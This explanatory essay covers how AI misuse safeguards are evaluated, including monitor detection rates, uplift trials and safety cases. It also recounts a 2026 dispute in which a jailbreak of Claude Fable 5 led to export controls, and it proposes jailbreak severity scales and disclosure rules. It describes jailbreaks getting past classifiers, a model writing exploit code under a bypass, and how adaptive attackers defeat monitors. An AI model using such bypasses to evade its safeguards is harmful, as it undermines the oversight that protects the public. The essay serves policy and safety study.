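The jailbreak hardly reduced the model's ability, so an attacker who got past the blocking could have used nearly all of it. The blocking prevented most of this use even before the repairs. The final 0% applies only to this jailbreak, and AISI found others.

This comparison is more informative than counting refusals, but it still measures the model's abilities rather than the attacker's. A model that completes a hacking task in a test may not enable a particular criminal to break into a particular hospital.

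### Detection, false positives and repair

The usual measure of a monitor is its detection rate, the share of harmful exchanges it flags. In a deliberately difficult test, OpenAI's monitors for GPT-5.6 flagged 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the hacking cases.

A hacker who sends ten harmful requests could still avoid detection, because a jailbreak that gets past the monitor once may get past it every time. If the monitor's failures were independent, the chance of it missing all ten would be less than one in a million. The test also contained only cases that OpenAI could collect or invent, so the detection rate for unfamiliar attacks could be much lower.

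Detection rates are hard to interpret without false positive rates, since a monitor that flags everything catches every attacker. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and acknowledges that they can interfere with harmless work. The tenfold figure alone doesn't show how much of the extra blocking stops attackers.

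The time a company takes to repair a bypass has a large effect in the case of the 50 attackers, but it is hard to measure from outside. A company can measure from when it learns of the bypass, but the danger starts earlier, when the first attacker finds it, and the company may never learn when that was. The repair should count as complete only once it also stops close variants of the jailbreak.

Davies had already argued for this emphasis in *Safeguards in 2025+* (2025). He thought it would probably be too hard to prevent jailbreaks forever, and more practical to find each one and train the model to resist it.

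### Why uplift is hard to measure

In the example, the model raises an attacker's chance of success from 0.2% to 1%. This uplift determines how much harm a safeguard can prevent, but it may be the hardest number to obtain.

In one AISI study, people without a scientific background tried to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, which is easier than carrying them out. The odds of writing a workable set were 4.7 times as high for those who used a leading AI model as for those who used only the internet. The benefit was clear, since the uncertainty range was 2.8 to 7.9 and a ratio of 1 would mean no benefit.

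In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do practical work in a real laboratory with either AI models or only the internet. About 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group completed a core set of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The models may still have helped. So few people finished that, by a rough calculation, the true difference could be anywhere from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 in favour of the AI group. AI might therefore have nearly doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would require about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as the trial had.

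Trials must be much larger when success is rarer. Distinguishing a 1% chance of success from a 0.2% chance, as in the invented case, would take nearly 1,500 people in each group. Each person would need training, supervision and months of laboratory time, and it would be unethical to let them try to make a real weapon. The models would also be old by the time the results came out. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and published when newer ones were already available.

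Estimates of uplift for the worst attacks will therefore depend heavily on expert judgement, which trials on harmless tasks can correct but not replace.

### From test results to a safety case

Evaluators can combine these measurements into an argument about risk. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, recommends five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, and against whom.
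2. List the planned safeguards, including those that control access and those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, with help from outsiders.
4. Plan regular reassessment after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

Step 1 prevents a company from choosing its target after seeing the results. Almost any result can count as success if the company promises only that its safeguard will resist misuse. Testers know what to try if the company instead promises that a novice with a small budget won't get useful help with a particular attack.

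The Frontier Model Forum describes similar practices among developers, who test safeguards separately and together, then judge whether the residual risk is acceptable.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) turns the five steps into a complete safety case for an imaginary company. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a stated setting. Several of the researchers worked at AISI.

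#### The requirement and the plan

The imaginary company starts with a limit on the harm its model may add, such as a number of expected deaths a year. It concentrates on novices with less than $30,000 because its experts have concluded that the model could exceed the limit only by helping such people along one particular route. If that conclusion is wrong, the safety case fails even if the rest of the argument is sound.

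The plan combines refusal training, classifiers, identity checks and bans. The company also pays for reports of jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. Every 24 hours, it retrains its safeguards on newly discovered jailbreaks.

#### The evidence

Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. Paid testers then try to get the model to answer them, and the company records how long each tester spends and how many useful answers they get. Each answer scores between 0, for no help, and 1, for as much help as the unguarded model would give.

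The result is a curve of effort against answers rather than a single success rate. Effort keeps rising if every answer requires a new jailbreak, but a tester who finds a universal jailbreak after seven hours can get the remaining answers with little more work.

Bans are tested separately, because constantly banning the testers would leave them little time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the company tells the testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account. Experts then adjust the estimate to account for methods the testers can't legally use.

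#### The attacker model and the residual risk

The company next estimates how attackers would respond to the extra work. In simplified notation, the harm that the guarded model adds each year is

U = a × D × (p₁ − p₀)

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the average damage from a success. The average chance of success is p₁ with the guarded model and p₀ without any model. For the 50 attackers, a is 50 and D is one attack. Since 80% get no help, p₁ is 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 1%, or 0.36%. Subtracting p₀, which is 0.2%, and multiplying by 50 gives the same 0.08 attacks a year.

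Clymer and colleagues calculate p₁ from the time that safeguards add to an attack, instead of assuming that they stop a fixed share of attackers. Suppose that 30 days of work with an unguarded model gives a novice a 2% chance of success, and that the testers' results imply that getting around the safeguards takes another 60 days. The novice then needs 90 days to reach the same 2%. If 25 of the 50 attackers would persist for 30 days but only five for 90, the safeguards reduce the number who reach a 2% chance from 25 to five.

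The seven hours in AISI's results add little to a project that takes months, so they wouldn't deter many people who had an expert's skill. The safeguard achieves more if novices need far longer, if searching for a jailbreak gets them banned, or if the company patches the jailbreak before they finish.

The estimate assumes, among other simplifications, that attackers send the same requests in the same order as they would to an unguarded model, and that their attempts don't influence one another. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a company can choose cautious values so that the errors overstate the risk. However, a company that is too cautious will keep raising false alarms, which burden it and its users for no benefit.

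#### Monitoring after release

Testing continues after release, when many more people can search for jailbreaks. The company promises to fix the problem within a month if its risk estimate approaches the limit. In an extreme case, it restricts access to the model.

Clymer and colleagues checked whether responding within a month is fast enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated all the safeguards. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to exceed the limit because novices needed time to complete their projects, so a one-month response would have been fast enough.

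The same promise would be useless against an attack that takes three days. Clymer and colleagues leave fast attacks as an open problem and say that their method suits harms that require many requests over days or weeks. It also works poorly when there are many routes to harm, since no set of requests can represent them all. The method gives a company a concrete way to connect jailbreak tests to the risk from a slow biological project, but it is much less convincing for hacking, where one good answer may be enough.

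### When testers find nothing

As with FAR.AI's dollar estimates, a search that finds no bypass gives only a lower bound on the effort needed to find one. Suppose testers work for 1,500 hours without success, and that similar testers would find bypasses at a constant average rate. If that rate were one per 500 hours, the testers would have had only a 5% chance of finding nothing. They can be fairly confident that a bypass takes people like them more than 500 hours on average, but they can't conclude that it takes 5,000 hours or that no bypass exists.

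Even the 500-hour figure applies only to people with similar methods, skill and access. For example, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-2026, while AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests. Both results can be right, because FAR.AI used only fixed attacks, while AISI's experts could see how the safeguards reacted and adapt their attacks. The two teams also had different standards for a universal jailbreak, and OpenAI was changing the system during AISI's tests.

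Someone who read only FAR.AI's result might have thought the model was nearly unbreakable. A report of "no bypass found" should therefore state who searched, for how long, with what access and with what methods. It should also give the date, because new techniques can make an old search irrelevant.

### Can a partial safeguard be worse than none?

Some critics argue that partial safeguards do more harm than good, because people who feel protected take more risks. This is true only if someone responds to the safeguard by doing something dangerous they would otherwise have avoided, and the added danger exceeds the harm the safeguard prevents.

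One version of the argument is that a company may sell the public a dangerous model it would otherwise have kept private, because it trusts the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues expected safeguards to become "load bearing", meaning that safe release would depend on them. Developers do base release decisions on safeguards. Anthropic, for example, relied on strict classifiers when it released Fable 5 to the public.

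Whether the safeguard makes things worse then depends on what would have happened without it. With the 50 attackers, releasing the model with the safeguard adds 0.08 attacks a year, compared with 0.4 if the model is released without it and zero if the model isn't released. A decision about release also has to weigh the harm from the guarded model against its benefits, including help for defenders.

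A company might also use the safeguard to justify releasing a stronger model. Suppose it would otherwise have released the original model unguarded, adding 0.4 attacks a year. Instead it releases a model that gives attackers a 5% chance of success, with a safeguard that stops 80% of them from getting help. The stronger model adds 50 × (5% − 0.2%) × 0.2, or 0.48 attacks a year, so the public is worse off even though the safeguard works as well as the company claimed.

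The other version concerns false assurance. A government may neglect DNA screening, or a hospital may postpone its software updates, because it believes AI companies have dealt with the threat. In the invented case, the total risk from all tools is 0.5 attacks a year without the safeguard and 0.18 with it. Neglect would have to multiply the remaining risk by about 2.8 to cancel the benefit. That could happen if officials abandoned an important defence, but not if they only became a little complacent.

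Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether safeguards lead people to take more risks. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, which offset the lives it saved. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied seat belt laws in 2003 and found that wearing belts reduced deaths overall, with no significant sign of more dangerous driving. Unlike drivers, AI companies can earn a great deal by taking the extra risk, so the seat belt evidence is more reassuring about complacent users than about decisions to release a model.

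The best reply to the argument about release is to limit total risk, as Clymer and colleagues' safety case does, rather than set a minimum standard for the safeguard. A company that wants to release a stronger model must then show that its safeguards have improved enough to compensate. This works only if the company estimates uplift honestly and someone can check the estimate. If the company sets the limit itself and chooses favourable numbers, the safety case could become another source of false assurance.

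## A hard case: the 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how much a single bypass mattered. The dispute took the company's most capable public model offline for nearly three weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Both sides had serious arguments, but much of the story comes from unnamed officials or from only one of the parties.

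### Release and withdrawal

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave selected defenders Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. A week earlier, President Trump had issued an executive order on testing the most advanced models before release. The order was voluntary and explicitly avoided a licensing system, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn him that people could jailbreak Anthropic's new models, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and written a report about it. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power.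 Amazon has said only that governments often ask for its advice on security and that it doesn't discuss the details.

Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called again at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, and didn't explain the threat. The formal order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required a licence to provide either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

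The order didn't forbid Americans from using the models, but they lost access too. The law firm Steptoe explains that, under a rule on "deemed exports", giving a foreign national access to a controlled technology inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

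On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a "fragile truce".

### The government's case

Officials had good reason to take the warning seriously. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model behind stronger safeguards, so a bypass might give that ability to anyone with an account. The warning was also more credible because it came from a company that would lose money if Anthropic did badly.

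Outsiders had already reached the restricted Mythos model in April using information from a data breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). The White House says it first threatened export controls about two weeks before the June order, after learning that a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had revoked this access without any such threat.

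David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the most detailed public account of the government's position. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that Amodei had declined, and that the government had then acted reluctantly. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that a senior official called the controls a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that another official blamed the company's reaction to the government's concerns.

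Anthropic also knew before the launch that its safeguards could be beaten. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites the company's own documentation for this. It also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks by AI agents within days. An administration official complained that Anthropic had released the model knowing a jailbreak could happen, but every other developer of a leading model could face the same complaint.

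One official gave Axios a different reason for the order, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. This is the argument for an adaptation buffer, and it doesn't depend on how serious Amazon's bypass was. It is a reasonable argument for delaying Fable 5 but a much weaker one for Mythos 5, because vetted defenders were using that model to find and repair flaws, and their access had nothing to do with the safeguards Amazon had got past.

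### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the evening of the order, called the bypass narrow. The company had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the AI Security Institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

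At launch, the company had said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. It had layered its safeguards to keep jailbreaks either narrow or expensive and to catch the ones that worked. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow bypass, no leading developer could release anything new.

Outside experts supported much of this. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who set up Microsoft's first programme to pay people for finding flaws. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, and that the model had given the researchers the kind of help every model should give defenders. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Bracy reports that the signatories thought Anthropic's models were good at finding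 flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

Anthropic also objected to the process. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants this done under a law with clear and fair procedures. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* similarly argues that the government had no binding framework for such decisions, so it could withdraw models case by case, and companies might suspect officials of picking favourites.

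Anthropic's first statement left out the important fact that Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. The company disclosed this in its fuller account of 30 June. Exploit development is among the tasks Fable 5 should block under Anthropic's rules, yet the company described the behaviour as borderline and as routine defensive work. Under those rules, the bypass was a real failure of the safeguards, even if little harm could come of it.

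### Conflicting accounts

On several points, the two sides contradict each other or only one of them has spoken:

| Question | Government side | Anthropic side |
|---|---|---|
| Did the government agree to the release? | Officials say the company failed to honour the executive order. | The company says it had explicit approval. |
| Did Anthropic refuse to repair the bypass? | Sacks says Amodei declined both to fix it and to withdraw the model. | A source close to the company says it didn't refuse to resolve the issue. |
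| Had a Chinese-linked group used the bypass? | Unnamed sources say officials suspected this. | The company says officials never raised Chinese access in these talks. |
| What did government testers think of the safeguards? | The only available account is Anthropic's. | The company says they considered both the old and new versions extraordinarily strong. |

The argument over whether Anthropic refused to act may be partly about timing. Anthropic needed to train a new classifier to block the bypass, which it couldn't do in 90 minutes. If that was the deadline, it could comply only by withdrawing the model, and it may have refused to do that while being willing to work on a fix. However, a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company first called the bypass "not a real issue" and said it would do nothing.

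If the suspicion about China were true, it would matter most, because misuse would already have happened. But Nolan notes that it was unclear what evidence the government had or how it had formed this suspicion.

The testers in the last row work for CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. If Anthropic has reported their opinion accurately, the department's own specialists thought well of safeguards that the department had treated as a threat to national security. That would strongly support the company's case, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in how people understand that opinion.

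### Foolproof or secure enough?

It is uncertain whether officials ever demanded a model that nobody could jailbreak. Axios mentioned such a model as one way to end the dispute but added that perfect resistance might be impossible. No useful general-purpose model is likely to have a foolproof safeguard. Sacks described a smaller demand, which was to fix one known bypass.

If a government orders a withdrawal after every report of a minor bypass, the smaller demand in effect becomes a demand for a foolproof model, because testers will keep finding minor bypasses. If someone reported a new one 60 days after each time the model returned, and each report took it offline for another 19 days, the model would be unavailable about a quarter of the time.

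In the end, the government accepted something closer to "secure enough". Anthropic's new classifier still occasionally lets the reported technique through. The company promised to give officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, notify them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work with the government and its competitors on a voluntary industry standard. These promises should let officials judge the next bypass from their own tests rather than from a competitor's report and the developer's reply, though none of them makes a model unbreakable.

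### How much the bypass added

Both sides seem to have judged the bypass by whether it gave attackers an ability they couldn't get elsewhere. An administration official told Axios that the government didn't see other models as national security threats because none exceeded the level of Mythos. The two sides disagreed about whether Amazon's bypass provided such an ability.

Anthropic gave other models the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, among others, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. All eight models that attempted the exploit demonstration succeeded, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The outputs in Amazon's report therefore added almost no risk beyond what other models already posed.

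These tests are weaker evidence of what an attacker could have done with the same bypass. Amazon's researchers had used it on known flaws, which may have appeared in a model's training data and are therefore easier to find than new ones. A more informative test would use the bypass on tasks that only Mythos 5 can complete and count how many Fable 5 then completes. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it published no results from such a test.

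Officials who had just received the report couldn't have known any of this. Suppose they thought there was a 20% chance that the bypass released the model's full hacking ability, and that criminals would then do $20 million of damage a day. The expected damage is $4 million a day, so pausing the model is worthwhile if the outage costs honest users $2 million a day. If two days of testing then reduce the chance to 1%, the expected damage falls to $200,000 a day, and the outage costs ten times as much as it saves.

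These figures are invented, but they show the difference between two decisions that the order combined. Uncertainty can justify pausing a model for a few days, but a government needs evidence that the bypass is serious to keep the model offline for weeks. The government has not made any such evidence public.

### What the repair cost

The outage itself did the most harm. According to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said UK hospitals had been piloting it. Just Security points out that allied governments had been relying on Mythos to find vulnerabilities in critical systems, so the order also interrupted defensive work.

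The new classifier also produced more false positives, though Anthropic didn't say how many. When it blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and in Anthropic's tests that model could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. If those tests are right, the repair prevented almost no harm, so its targetedness was close to zero. Honest users were interrupted more often mainly so that the government would let the model return. The repair was more useful if the same bypass would also have worked for more dangerous tasks.

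The dispute did some harm to the United States' standing as a supplier of AI. Politicians in France and Britain said it showed the danger of relying on technology that a foreign government can switch off. A week earlier, a presidential memorandum had said that no company should be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on. Just Security observes that the government then made Anthropic do much the same to America's allies. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might also become less open with the government about their models.

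### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The two sides had no agreed way to describe how severe the bypass was. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks used for hacking, which it had developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first, as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains.

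Anthropic's scale scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

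Capability gain is high if the model's answers would help even an expert hacker, while ease of weaponization is high if the attacker doesn't need to be good at using language models. A jailbreak that gives answers useful even to an expert hacker, but works only for someone with months of practice at prompting, would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

The sum of the four scores determines the jailbreak's level, which is CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, a CJS-4 jailbreak is 125 times as serious as a CJS-1.

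If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy and widely known it is. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the calculated level, for example because the jailbreak can't be fixed soon or because it revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it.

The power to raise a level is necessary because adding scores can give misleading results. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that gives expert-level help with one target, but is secret and very hard to use, might score 4 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 4. One that helps only slightly, but is easy, public and works on everything, would score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. The second may deserve the higher level if thousands of petty criminals use it, but if the first lets a skilled gang shut down a power grid, its score of 4 badly understates the danger.

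#### The same flaw at different times

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with three hypothetical cases involving Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Two are set in that month, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw at the time. A jailbreak that made a model reveal the flaw would have given attackers something new, so the jailbreak gets a higher level. In the third case, someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets the same answer. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

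The model does the same thing in all three cases, and only the alternatives differ. The scale therefore includes counterfactual risk, so a jailbreak can become less severe without being fixed, because open-weight models catch up.

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 would be CJS-0, because weaker models gave the same help. If the bypass had unlocked abilities unique to Mythos, its capability gain score could have been as high as 4. The scale would have focused both sides on this factual disagreement, though it wouldn't have settled the dispute by itself.

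Like other measures of counterfactual risk, the scale can give misleading scores when several companies use it at once. If one jailbreak works on the two most capable models, each developer could point to the other's model and score its own capability gain as zero. Developers should therefore compare what a jailbroken model provides with what attackers can get elsewhere without a jailbreak.

#### A rival set of axes

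The axes that CNAS proposed on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, overlap with Anthropic's:

| CNAS axis | Meaning | Closest axis in Anthropic's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Works on one prompt, many in a domain, or many domains | Breadth |
| Depth | Works for one exchange, a conversation, or a long task by an AI agent | None |
| Unlocks | How dangerous the released content is, compared with what is already available | Capability gain |
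| Diffusion | How many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak | Discoverability and, in part, ease of weaponization |

CNAS's depth axis is a useful addition because a jailbreak that works for a single answer may help someone understand a flaw, while one that lasts through a long task could let an agent carry out much of an attack. Within a few days, the AI Security Institute had a jailbreak of Fable 5 that lasted through a long task, and Anthropic's scale has no separate score for depth. CNAS also covers biology and other subjects, while Anthropic's draft covers only hacking. But CNAS gives no rule for combining its four axes, so two officials could agree on all of them and still reach different conclusions.

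The bigger difference is that CNAS wants the government to do the grading. CAISI and the National Security Agency would run a permanent process to receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and try it on other companies' models. In June, that last step would have let the government independently check Anthropic's claim that the bypass added nothing.

#### Grading one's own product

Anthropic drafted its scale within weeks of a dispute over its own model, and the scale yields the lowest possible score when applied to Anthropic's account of that dispute. A developer that grades jailbreaks of its own models has a reason to score them low. The floor rule stops a company from lowering the final level, but the company can still choose low scores at the start, and a zero for capability gain ends the process.

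The draft still has some value. Its emphasis on capability gain is sound, and CNAS reached a similar view independently of the company. FAR.AI's study *AI Security Leaderboard* shows that an outside group can test several companies' models in the same way, and outsiders could also apply the severity scale.

An older score shows how the choice of axes affects a jailbreak's rating. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a programme that rewards people who report jailbreaks, rates them from 0 to 10. A technique that works on every company and model tested gets four points for that alone, and the rest depend on how flexible it is and how dangerous the answers are. 0DIN's score rises when a jailbreak affects many models, but Anthropic's falls when many models give the same help anyway. 0DIN's score suits someone looking for techniques that threaten the whole industry, while Anthropic's suits someone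 deciding whether to withdraw one product.

Since July, the idea has gained support beyond Anthropic and its original partners. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) endorsed the scale in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* and urged other developers to join the work and extend it to other catastrophic risks. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, proposed its own rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*), which are close to Anthropic's criteria. A shared rating system would make companies' results easier to compare, but developers would still write the rules for their own products. There is no sign yet that a regulator has adopted either system.

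### Where to report a jailbreak

A severity scale is useful only if the people who find jailbreaks can report them. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers and found the process poor. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including the model's guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

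Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a real route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, both companies require researchers to join a programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Unless Anthropic consents, its agreement forbids them to discuss even jailbreaks it has already fixed. A researcher who finds a technique that works on several companies' models may be unable to warn the other companies.

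After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic opened a much less restrictive channel for reporting jailbreaks that enable hacking, which anyone can use without signing such an agreement. Researchers aren't paid, but they can tell other affected companies and can publish once they agree on timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the hacking channel is better than the one for biology because of outside pressure, not any difference in danger.

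They want non-disclosure agreements to protect the prompts and harmful answers while letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. They also want researchers to be free to tell governments and other affected developers what they found. Companies would publish their grading criteria, and an independent expert would hear appeals. If a company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision and the company would count it in published statistics.

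In the longer term, they propose a clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them and notify every affected company and the relevant authorities at once. It would then give companies a limited time to make repairs before publication, and report how long each one took. The CERT Coordination Center has been such a body for software security since 1988, and in July 2026 a group of university researchers released a tool that sends it reports about AI flaws.

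Such a body could have graded Amazon's report before anyone decided to withdraw the model. However, its collection of working jailbreaks would be a target for thieves, and companies would have to cooperate. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, also tests models for developers, so it might gain work if outside testers had a larger role. Even so, reports that go straight from one company to a cabinet secretary are a poor basis for deciding how dangerous a rival's product is.

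### Four standards for a regulator

A government that wants to avoid another improvised order has to decide what it will require of safeguards that can fail. Each of the main options would have treated Fable 5 differently:

| Standard | What it would have required in June 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No bypass | Withdrawal until nobody could find another bypass | No general-purpose model could stay on sale |
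| No severe bypass | Nothing urgent on Anthropic's evidence, but withdrawal if the bypass released Mythos-level abilities | Someone has to grade the bypass quickly and credibly |
| Minimum set of defences | Probably nothing | A company can have the right defences and run them badly |
| Repair deadline | A working repair within the time allowed | A long deadline is useless against fast attacks, and a short one encourages crude repairs |

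A no-bypass rule is simple to enforce, since a single demonstration proves a violation. But it would let any competitor remove a rival's product by finding a minor flaw. By December 2025, the AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so a consistent regulator would have had to withdraw them all. Attackers could then have turned to open-weight models, while many defenders would have lost the hosted models they used.

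A ban on severe bypasses comes closest to what both sides said they cared about. It might also have covered cases more serious than this one, such as the institute's universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 for hacking. The severity of those jailbreaks would depend on how much the model added to attackers' other tools, so a regulator would need testers who can assess that within days.

A minimum set of defences is easier to check in advance. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) announces a set drafted by FAR.AI, made up entirely of measures that competing developers already use. Fable 5 would probably have met this standard, because it had classifiers, monitoring and access controls as well as refusal training. It would have put more pressure on the developers of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose models FAR.AI's testers jailbroke cheaply the following month. But if a regulator only checks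 that the safeguards are installed, an attacker who has already found a bypass has more time to use it.

A repair deadline limits how long each bypass lasts, on the assumption that some will happen. The government lifted its controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, by which time Anthropic had its new classifier. The company would therefore have met a one-month deadline but might have missed a one-week deadline. A month is reasonable for a minor bypass, but even a week could be too long for one that gave users access to the model's full hacking ability.

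These standards work better together. A regulator could require the minimum defences before release, grade each reported bypass by severity, and set the repair deadline accordingly, perhaps a month for a minor bypass and a day for a critical one. The model would stay online unless the company missed the deadline or the danger was too great to wait for a repair. On the public evidence, Anthropic would have had to repair Amazon's bypass but not withdraw Fable 5.

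When officials and the company disagree about severity, as they did in June, there are also options short of a complete shutdown. CNAS lists several, including limiting access to users with verified identities. Anthropic could also have sent every cybersecurity question to an older model while testers examined the report, much as it was already doing with nearly all biology questions. That would have inconvenienced security staff for a few days and not affected most other users, but it would have failed if the bypass also hid the subject of a request. The voluntary executive order gave officials no power to impose such a step. They already had the power to impose export controls, and the rules on nationality turned a dispute about one safeguard into a shutdown for everyone.
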